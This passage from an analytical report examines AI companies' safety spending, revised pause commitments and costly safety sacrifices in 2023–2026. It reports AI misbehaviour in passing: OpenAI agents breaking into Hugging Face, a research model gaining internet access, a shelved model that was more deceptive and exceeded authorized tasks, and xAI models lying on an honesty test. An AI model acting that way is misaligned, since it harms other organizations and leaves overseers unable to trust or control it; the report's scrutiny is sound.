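OpenAI has since closed other groups concerned with safety. Miles Brundage left in October 2024, and the company moved the rest of his AGI Readiness team to other groups. That team had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for more powerful AI. In February 2026 OpenAI also broke up its small Mission Alignment team, which explained the company's mission to staff and the public. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of its members to work on generative AI products. By contrast, Google DeepMind formed a new organization for AI safety and alignment in February 2024.

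Creating or disbanding a safety team is weaker evidence of a change in spending than headlines suggest, because people who move to another team may continue the same research, and a new team may consist largely of people who were already doing the work. According to Leike, most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined Superalignment, so the launch added fewer safety researchers than the new team's size implied. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to 16 is more informative because it covers several teams, but it is one former employee's count of one kind of safety work.

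The Future of Life Institute surveyed nine AI companies about their safety practices for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Reviewers may have missed staff whom the company never mentioned in public, but xAI could easily have told them about a substantial team by responding to the survey.

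### Money for outside research

Grants are easier to count than staff because the firm states how much it is giving to an outside recipient. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several charitable donors in creating an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. Two months later, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, announced $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI has also funded research on AI and mental health. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had budgeted $2 million for these grants and received more than 1,000 applications.

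The OpenAI Foundation has promised far more, initially committing $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". In March 2026 it said it would invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, runs the AI resilience work, which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. The foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI becomes more valuable as the company succeeds, so this is the clearest way commercial success could pay for safety.

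It is uncertain how much of the money will reach safety, because OpenAI's answers to the survey didn't divide the $25 billion between health and AI resilience. If a quarter of the first $1 billion went to AI resilience, that $250 million would be twenty-five times the size of the 2023 grant program. But outside grants can't replace spending inside the firm, because even if a university team invents a better test for dangerous abilities, only OpenAI can decide to run it and wait for the results.

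### What the latest figures show

US accounting rules require listed companies to report their total research and development costs, but not how much of that goes to safety. The most useful figure so far is one that Anthropic disclosed voluntarily on 17 September 2026. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

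Anthropic chose to report computing partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Outside evaluators working inside the company will monitor such figures, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. For now, the 6% is Anthropic's own estimate for about a week. It can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20% because it is a share of research computing, while OpenAI's figure was a share of all the computing OpenAI had secured.

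Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If half of that went to research, as roughly half of OpenAI's computing did in 2025, the 6% figure implies that safety research used about $300 million of computing, or 1.8% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. The amount would be $180 million if research took 30% of the total and $420 million if it took 70%. These very rough estimates assume that the week in July was typical, and they exclude salaries and any safeguards that run while the company serves customers.

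Anthropic has enough cash to spend more on safety. Even a rich company can run short of chips, but it still decides how to divide the ones it has between safety and other work.

OpenAI has disclosed the cost of one safeguard, a system it introduced in August 2026 to monitor its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023. If the system covered a tenth of the company's computing, it would add 2% to the total. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra computing.

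The company introduced this monitoring while losing billions of dollars a quarter, so a firm without profits can still increase its safety spending. The immediate causes were the break-in at Hugging Face in July and worrying test results from an unreleased model. In this case, fear of an accident seems to explain the increase better than revenue does.

### Safety spending over time

No leading AI developer appears to publish yearly figures comparing its safety spending with its revenue. The nearest substitute is the share of a company's published research that is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses a language model to judge from each publication's title whether it is about safety, and a statistical model to estimate how the share changed over time at each company.

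The results are hard to compare between companies because Google DeepMind's count comes from an index of papers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's come from posts on their websites. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* suggests that DeepMind's figure is probably closer to the share of time its researchers spend on safety. Publication counts can also mislead about a single company. A firm that publishes its safety research but keeps its best methods for building models secret will appear to devote more of its research to safety than it does, and safety's share of its publications will rise if it becomes more secretive about those methods.

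Growth in computing is a better indication of whether the amount spent on safety has risen. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year. If research has kept a steady share of that spending, safety's share of research computing would have had to fall from about 24% to 6% in the past year for spending on safety computing not to have grown. A drop that steep seems unlikely, so the amount has probably risen. It is still unclear whether safety's share has changed, because spending on safety computing would have doubled even if the share had fallen by half, from 12% to 6%.

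More revenue also brings more customers, whose requests compete with safety research for the same chips. Epoch AI found that research's share of OpenAI's computing fell from 2024 to 2025, when it was about half. In Gan's model, taking computing for safety only from what is used to serve customers reduces the danger almost as much as the best rule that also cuts capabilities research, with a difference of less than one percentage point. A firm that did this would serve its customers less, even though their payments are supposed to fund its safety work.

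## How firms have rewritten their safety commitments

Outsiders can compare a firm's safety framework with earlier versions, though they can't easily see how the firm divides its computing power. The most important changes concern pause commitments. According to Axios, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped an earlier promise to pause development near specified danger thresholds.

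### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model gained a certain dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place before training or releasing it. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It gave a detailed definition of ASL-3, the level above the one its models then needed, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because models that would need them were still several generations away.

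The table shows the main changes that Anthropic has since recorded on its website (Anthropic, 2026) and in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It omits versions 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4, which kept the structure of version 3.0.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What Anthropic added or tightened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Tests every six months instead of three; early signs of autonomy led to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | A threshold for models that speed up AI research; outside experts' input on assessments |
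| 2.1 (March 2025) | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for models that could help state weapons programs |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No more promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, outside review in some cases |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Nothing | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |

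Most of the additions concern what Anthropic must study, publish or show to others. The most burdensome rule it removed could have stopped it from training or releasing a model.

Some of the smaller changes are hard to judge. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and that some of them had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter schedule had made teams test often rather than well. That reason is believable and three days hardly matter, but a firm that simply found the deadline inconvenient could have given the same explanation.

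Version 2.2 is more troubling because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from many users getting around a model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy, later wrote that staff had disagreed about whether the earlier standard covered technical employees with authorized access. He thought that stopping them from stealing a model would have been unrealistic in the time available. If the earlier standard did require this, the revision let Anthropic release a model that it would otherwise have had to hold back.

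### What version 3 removed

Under the earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Version 3 of the policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to the recommendations only under certain conditions, most of which depend on its rivals.

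Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model could compress two years of AI progress into one make a strong argument that even teams backed by powerful governments couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyze detailed logs of its AI development, test the model's alignment and publish the results. The plan doesn't oblige the company to stop if the research fails. Anthropic describes the targets in its new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

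Version 3 makes some decisions harder to hide. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. If a major reason for going ahead is that other firms' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. However, the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy itself.

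The new version probably made no immediate difference to what Anthropic could release. Two weeks earlier, the company had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the next threshold for automating AI research, although it found this "increasingly difficult" to establish. But Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing even higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the corresponding security requirements in that time without a pause, perhaps for years, or restrictions with a similar effect. Anthropic therefore removed its promise before it required such a disruption, but after the company could foresee one.

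In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate to do so. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification doesn't restore the commitment.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

According to GovAI, Karnofsky led the development of version 3. He defended it in a long personal post, took significant responsibility for it, and said he had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he has both a professional and a family interest in the company's success.

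He was most concerned that the threat of a forced pause distorted people's judgment. He described pressure both to find that models lacked dangerous abilities and to conclude that safeguards would be strong enough, and he expected that pressure to grow as models improved.

The more a warning would cost a firm, the longer the firm may wait to give it. Suppose a firm considers only its own losses and expects to lose $10 billion if it overlooks a real danger. If declaring the danger means adding filters that cost $1 billion, the firm should declare it once it is more than 10% sure the danger is real. If declaring it means a pause that costs $8 billion, the firm will wait until it is more than 80% sure.

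Companies can rarely be sure how dangerous a model is. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models would give amateurs little help in making chemical or biological weapons. Nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it couldn't show that the danger was high either. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and Karnofsky expects AI companies to spend a long time in it. He argues that a company that paused while the evidence was ambiguous would look alarmist, persuade few others to stop, and probably help its competitors raise money and hire staff.

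Karnofsky also thought that the higher safety levels had stopped motivating people. Reaching ASL-3 required many departments to cooperate on filters that were hard for users to trick, and he believes they wouldn't have managed it without something like the policy. The levels above seemed to require protection against governments' best hackers, which Anthropic quotes RAND, a research institute, as calling "currently not possible". Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make gradual improvements and hope they would never have to meet the requirement. Karnofsky compared the new goals to a runner's personal record, which is more useful to aim for than a world record.

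Karnofsky added that a pause by one company had never been a central purpose of these policies. METR, a research group that tests AI models, developed the idea with him in 2023 and suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals raced ahead. Karnofsky preferred to revise the policy openly and early. He feared that if Anthropic waited until the last moment, other developers would learn that they could discard such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

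This is a good case against setting targets that nobody can reach, but the argument about distorted judgment supports more than one remedy. Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let outsiders who lose nothing from a pause decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3 takes a small step toward this by requiring outside review, but only when a Risk Report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the report's public version leaves out important information. Karnofsky explained that it is hard to find qualified reviewers with no ties to Anthropic. Removing the fixed consequence may make staff more honest about whether a model is dangerous, but it also means that declaring a model dangerous protects the public less.

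Critics were angriest about the suggestion that people had read too much into the original promise. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but he pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when rivals did not follow similar rules. That reservation protects Anthropic from the charge of breaking its own rules, but it also made the pause commitment weaker from the start than many people believed.

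### OpenAI's revisions in both directions

OpenAI's December 2023 Preparedness Framework limited the deployment or development of models based on their level of risk, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the model's risk after safeguards as medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

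In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these ratings with a broader judgment. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model with a "High" dangerous capability before deploying it. For a "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI promised to describe its safeguards in separate reports and called the framework a "living document". The old ratings also depended on judgment, so the change in wording matters less than it may seem. But OpenAI also stopped using the framework to track whether its models were dangerously persuasive, leaving that risk to its other policies.

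In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A firm can also weaken a rule by interpreting it narrowly. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for such a model, in case it pursued goals its developers didn't intend. Gallagher reports that OpenAI acknowledged its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. But OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had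 no robust way to test. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear, but nobody outside OpenAI had the power to settle the question before the release.

Later that year OpenAI moved in the other direction. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. It was unclear who would apply the new rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed both a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and OpenAI's response that the team still existed.

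In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior.) On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for research, staff use and public release. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It would be much easier for an auditor to check these measures than to judge whether OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" a risk.

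Both companies have also written separate documents for regulators. Just before SB 53 took effect in California, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's main policy, with no binding safeguards for its risk levels. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). If the state can enforce only the document that a firm wrote to comply with the law, the firm can revise its more demanding voluntary policy with little legal risk.

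### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind said in its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, that it would pause work or take other precautions if a model neared a dangerous level of capability before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it made this commitment less certain by adding that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. That September it extended the framework to models that might manipulate people or resist human control.

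Google also promised to re-evaluate a model after an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It didn't define "material", which left room for dispute when it relied on older evaluations for its updated Deep Think mode.

Meta's February 2025 framework was stricter in one respect, because it required the company to stop developing any model that reached its critical risk level. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already provide the same help, Meta could argue that its own model had not reached that level.

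A precise limit doesn't guarantee that a firm will keep its commitment either. According to Gallagher, xAI finished its framework in August 2025, six months late, and committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model, although such models often act with less supervision than a chatbot. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit.

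All five companies had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can keep that promise by raising them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors, which remained in version 3.4, the July revision. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risks, it will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also manage, Anthropic will make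 a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

These commitments do not require Anthropic to wait if it is roughly level with a rival whose safeguards are weak, which may be the most likely situation. A single such rival also releases Anthropic from its promise to match careful competitors.

A good argument for conditional promises is that they let a firm be careful without losing customers to a rival that isn't, provided each can check on the other. Anthropic also argues that if only the careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

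Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether one of its conditions applies. The two firms' policies differ in what they require when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's clause keeps its requirements in place until the company confirms that the danger has changed. Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals begins only when it has strong evidence about all of them. With the same incomplete information, OpenAI would keep its safeguards, while Anthropic would not have to delay. OpenAI's default is safer, although its own executives decide when the evidence is good enough.

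When firms judge their own risk against that of rivals, the total risk can also rise even if each firm adds only a little. Suppose the AI models already in use carry a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of five firms considers an extra percentage point too small to matter. If each releases a model that adds one point, the chance rises to 7%. Each firm can truthfully say it added little to the existing risk, and each release makes the next one easier to excuse. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively.

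A common rule would remove the need for these clauses. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's proposal that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed thresholds. One reason for the proposal is that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. OpenAI did not decide what the first threshold would be or what developers would have to do to pass it.

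### What three scorecards measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept their 2023 pledges. Stelling and colleagues scored the text of safety frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute graded companies' safety practices more generally.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
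| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | 37 indicators, graded by seven reviewers |
| Main evidence | Companies' own disclosures up to the end of 2024 | The published frameworks | Public policies, research, news reports and a survey |
| Highest score | 83% (OpenAI) | 34% (Anthropic) | C+ (Anthropic) |
| Average | 53% (mean) | 18% (median) | |
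| Lowest score | 13% (Apple) | 8% (Cohere) | Failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral |

The percentages aren't comparable. A company could score well in Wang and colleagues' study by publishing evidence of fairly ordinary practices, such as reporting a model's limitations. Stelling and colleagues compared young AI companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and acknowledged that low scores might be natural. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54% on their assessment.

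In Wang and colleagues' study, the companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and companies have good reason not to tell thieves how their security works. Some of the signatories also develop few models of their own. The study describes a single point in time, so it can't show whether companies were keeping their pledges better or worse than before. It also can't show whether they would have done the same things without pledging.

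Stelling and colleagues come closer to measuring durability. They found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific without clearly justifying the change. They don't recommend a verdict on such revisions, because outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening without a list of the changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes a changelog, which makes its revisions much easier to judge and may also be why the company is criticized so much for them.

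The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI as well as grading companies, and several of its reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger controls on AI. They accused the companies that had weakened their pause commitments of "moving the goalposts". That phrase is a judgment, but readers can confirm from Anthropic's policy that the company removed its unconditional promise. Mistral objected that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose business customers can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair point about ordinary business use, but it doesn't address people who download a model to misuse it.

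Overall scores can hide the loss of an important commitment. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's ranking even though the reviewers listed it among the companies that had weakened their promises to pause. On a scorecard with 65 equally weighted criteria, a company that dropped its pause commitment would lose at most 1.5 percentage points, but could gain 4.6 by adopting three new reporting practices.

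### Learning or retreat

A revision is more likely to reflect learning if the firm can point to evidence that would have justified the change even if the old rule had been no burden. Anthropic's discovery that its thresholds were ambiguous meets this standard, and it is a good reason to replace fixed tests with a broader argument about safety. But it doesn't justify leaving the company free to continue when it can't make that argument. Anthropic defends that freedom by pointing to what competitors would do and to a political climate hostile to regulation, which affect how burdensome and useful a pause would be but not how dangerous the model is. Version 3 therefore reflects some learning but also weakens Anthropic's commitment.

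A firm that revises its safety rules because it is learning should sometimes find that they were too lax. Anthropic added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI introduced new restrictions on training after an accident exposed a weakness. If a firm finds only that its expensive rules were mistaken, its explanations for the changes deserve less trust.

The timing of Anthropic's revisions fits the idea that a firm keeps a promise until keeping it costs more than the firm's reputation is worth. The company introduced ASL-3 safeguards when they came due, at what it called "reasonable costs", and dropped the pause commitment as a far larger cost approached. But as commercial stakes rose between 2023 and 2026, models also came much closer to the dangerous abilities that the first frameworks had treated as distant, rivals caught up, and American politics turned toward competitiveness and growth.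 Each of these changes would have made a pause harder to promise, so the order of events can't show how much each one mattered.

Google and Meta also weakened their pause commitments, according to the institute's reviewers, despite their advertising profits. Companies can therefore weaken commitments without being short of cash, although fear of losing to competitors could still explain all four cases. Karnofsky had been arguing for version 3 for about a year before Anthropic announced its $30 billion funding round, so the round itself probably didn't prompt the change.

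OpenAI adopted stricter rules in a year of heavy losses, which is the clearest evidence against a simple link between financial pressure and weaker commitments. It published the November rules two days after California sued it over the Hugging Face break-in. By then, a danger that had been hypothetical in 2023 had harmed another company and exposed OpenAI to possible legal costs.

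## When firms have given up time or revenue for safety

Outsiders can try to measure what a firm gives up when it halts a training run or turns away a customer. A firm gives up little by publishing or rewriting a policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. OpenAI has also described its safety measures as expensive.

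A sacrifice is good evidence that a firm cares about safety only if an indifferent firm would have been unlikely to make it. Economists call such a sacrifice a *costly signal*. Suppose outsiders think a firm is equally likely to care about safety or to be indifferent, and the firm then delays a model. If a firm that cares would delay 80% of the time and an indifferent one 60%, perhaps because a delay also avoids lawsuits, the chance that the firm cares rises only from 50% to 57%. If an indifferent firm would delay 5% of the time, it rises to 94%. A large sacrifice is therefore weak evidence if the firm gains as much in publicity, or would have lost more by not making it.

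### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, based on a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

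President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label for products that the government thinks could endanger its systems. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government could do this. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech, as Nolan reports. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, which rested on a 2018 law about secure procurement. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked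 power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic lost a $200 million contract because of the refusal, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Anthropic's accounts imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the contract was worth about four days of sales. Its other losses may be larger. Other agencies stopped buying, the appeals court's ruling also covers contractors that use Claude in the Pentagon's systems, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Even so, its revenue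 more than tripled between the first quarter and the third.

Anthropic's owners, including its founders and employees, bore the cost, and some objected. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, reports that investors complained that Amodei wouldn't listen even to experienced technology executives about the conflict.

The company may have gained the loyalty of staff and customers who dislike surveillance and autonomous weapons. But it could have avoided the whole cost by signing, and the Pentagon had threatened beforehand to label it a supply-chain risk. A firm indifferent to the safeguard would probably have signed, so the refusal is the best evidence among these cases that a company will lose money to keep one.

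Anthropic's refusal is evidence about that safeguard only. In the same month, the company dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Refusing the Pentagon risked the loss of one customer and its contractors, while a long pause would have endangered the whole business.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving its new Astra model.

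Astra gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down. On 7 August the company determined that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, at which its own framework requires safeguards during development. Astra played no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore faced both an accident and a rule that it would otherwise have had to break or rewrite in public.

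The pause used up research time, and OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its investors bore most of that cost. In return, the company reduced the chance of a second break-in, which would have been much harder to defend to customers or a court. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He may well be right about its motives, but a firm that didn't care about safety would also have had good reason to pause.

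OpenAI's second pause was broader. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This went well beyond the rule OpenAI had adopted in August, under which staff should pause a single run if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). But OpenAI was again responding to a failure of its own containment, so this pause was also partly forced.

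OpenAI had more choice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI had already paid to train it, and customers had to wait for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

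No accident or regulator forced OpenAI to shelve the model, so the decision is better evidence of concern for safety than the pauses are. But a business that lets an AI agent send email or edit its records doesn't want one that lies or exceeds its instructions, so shelving the model protected OpenAI's reputation for reliability as well as the public. The replacement also arrived quickly.

OpenAI also gave safety as a reason for delaying its stock market listing. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that Sam Altman called a 2026 listing unwise because work on safety and alignment was unfinished. People familiar with Anthropic's plans argued that recent debate about safety made a listing more necessary, since a public company faces stricter disclosure rules and outside scrutiny. Both arguments are reasonable, but they show how easily a company can explain a financial decision in terms of safety. OpenAI was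 losing billions of dollars a quarter, which is another good reason to wait.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said the delay would be longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

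Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of others in the preceding months (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company had also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. That could have been a bigger sacrifice than the training delay if the models were otherwise ready to sell, though this depends on how long the pause lasted.

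Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. By that measure, six weeks of work now produces as much progress as twelve weeks did a year earlier.

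But Anthropic didn't stop its research, and Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale work would recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

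Anthropic's other new restriction is a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable, but it can still use the model for safety research. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for every company but described Anthropic's own wait as an experiment, so the company can end it without breaking a promise.

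A 14-day wait does more than a single six-week delay if Anthropic repeats it with every model. Lifland projects that repeating the wait while AI increasingly automates AI research would delay the point at which AI fully automates that research by about two weeks, and the point at which it automates nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two", and 37 days is at most about a tenth of that.

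Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and thought Anthropic was slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He was criticizing how little the wait reduces the danger. A measure can be too small to protect the public and still cost the company money, but if research loses only a few days, the company's sacrifice is probably modest too.

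### How customers and investors reacted

Some customers disliked the idea of slower progress even before Anthropic announced its delay. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to slow development had unsettled startups that buy their models. A startup may design a product around abilities it expects the next model to have. Rojas points out that business customers also plan their software around release schedules, and rivals could win some of them by releasing models more often. This suggests that slowing down has a commercial cost, but worried customers don't necessarily leave, and Anthropic's existing models remained on sale.

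Investors' reaction is harder to interpret. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, 19 November, even as American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Five days later they fell below the offer price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, they rose 15.9% to $106.45 (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

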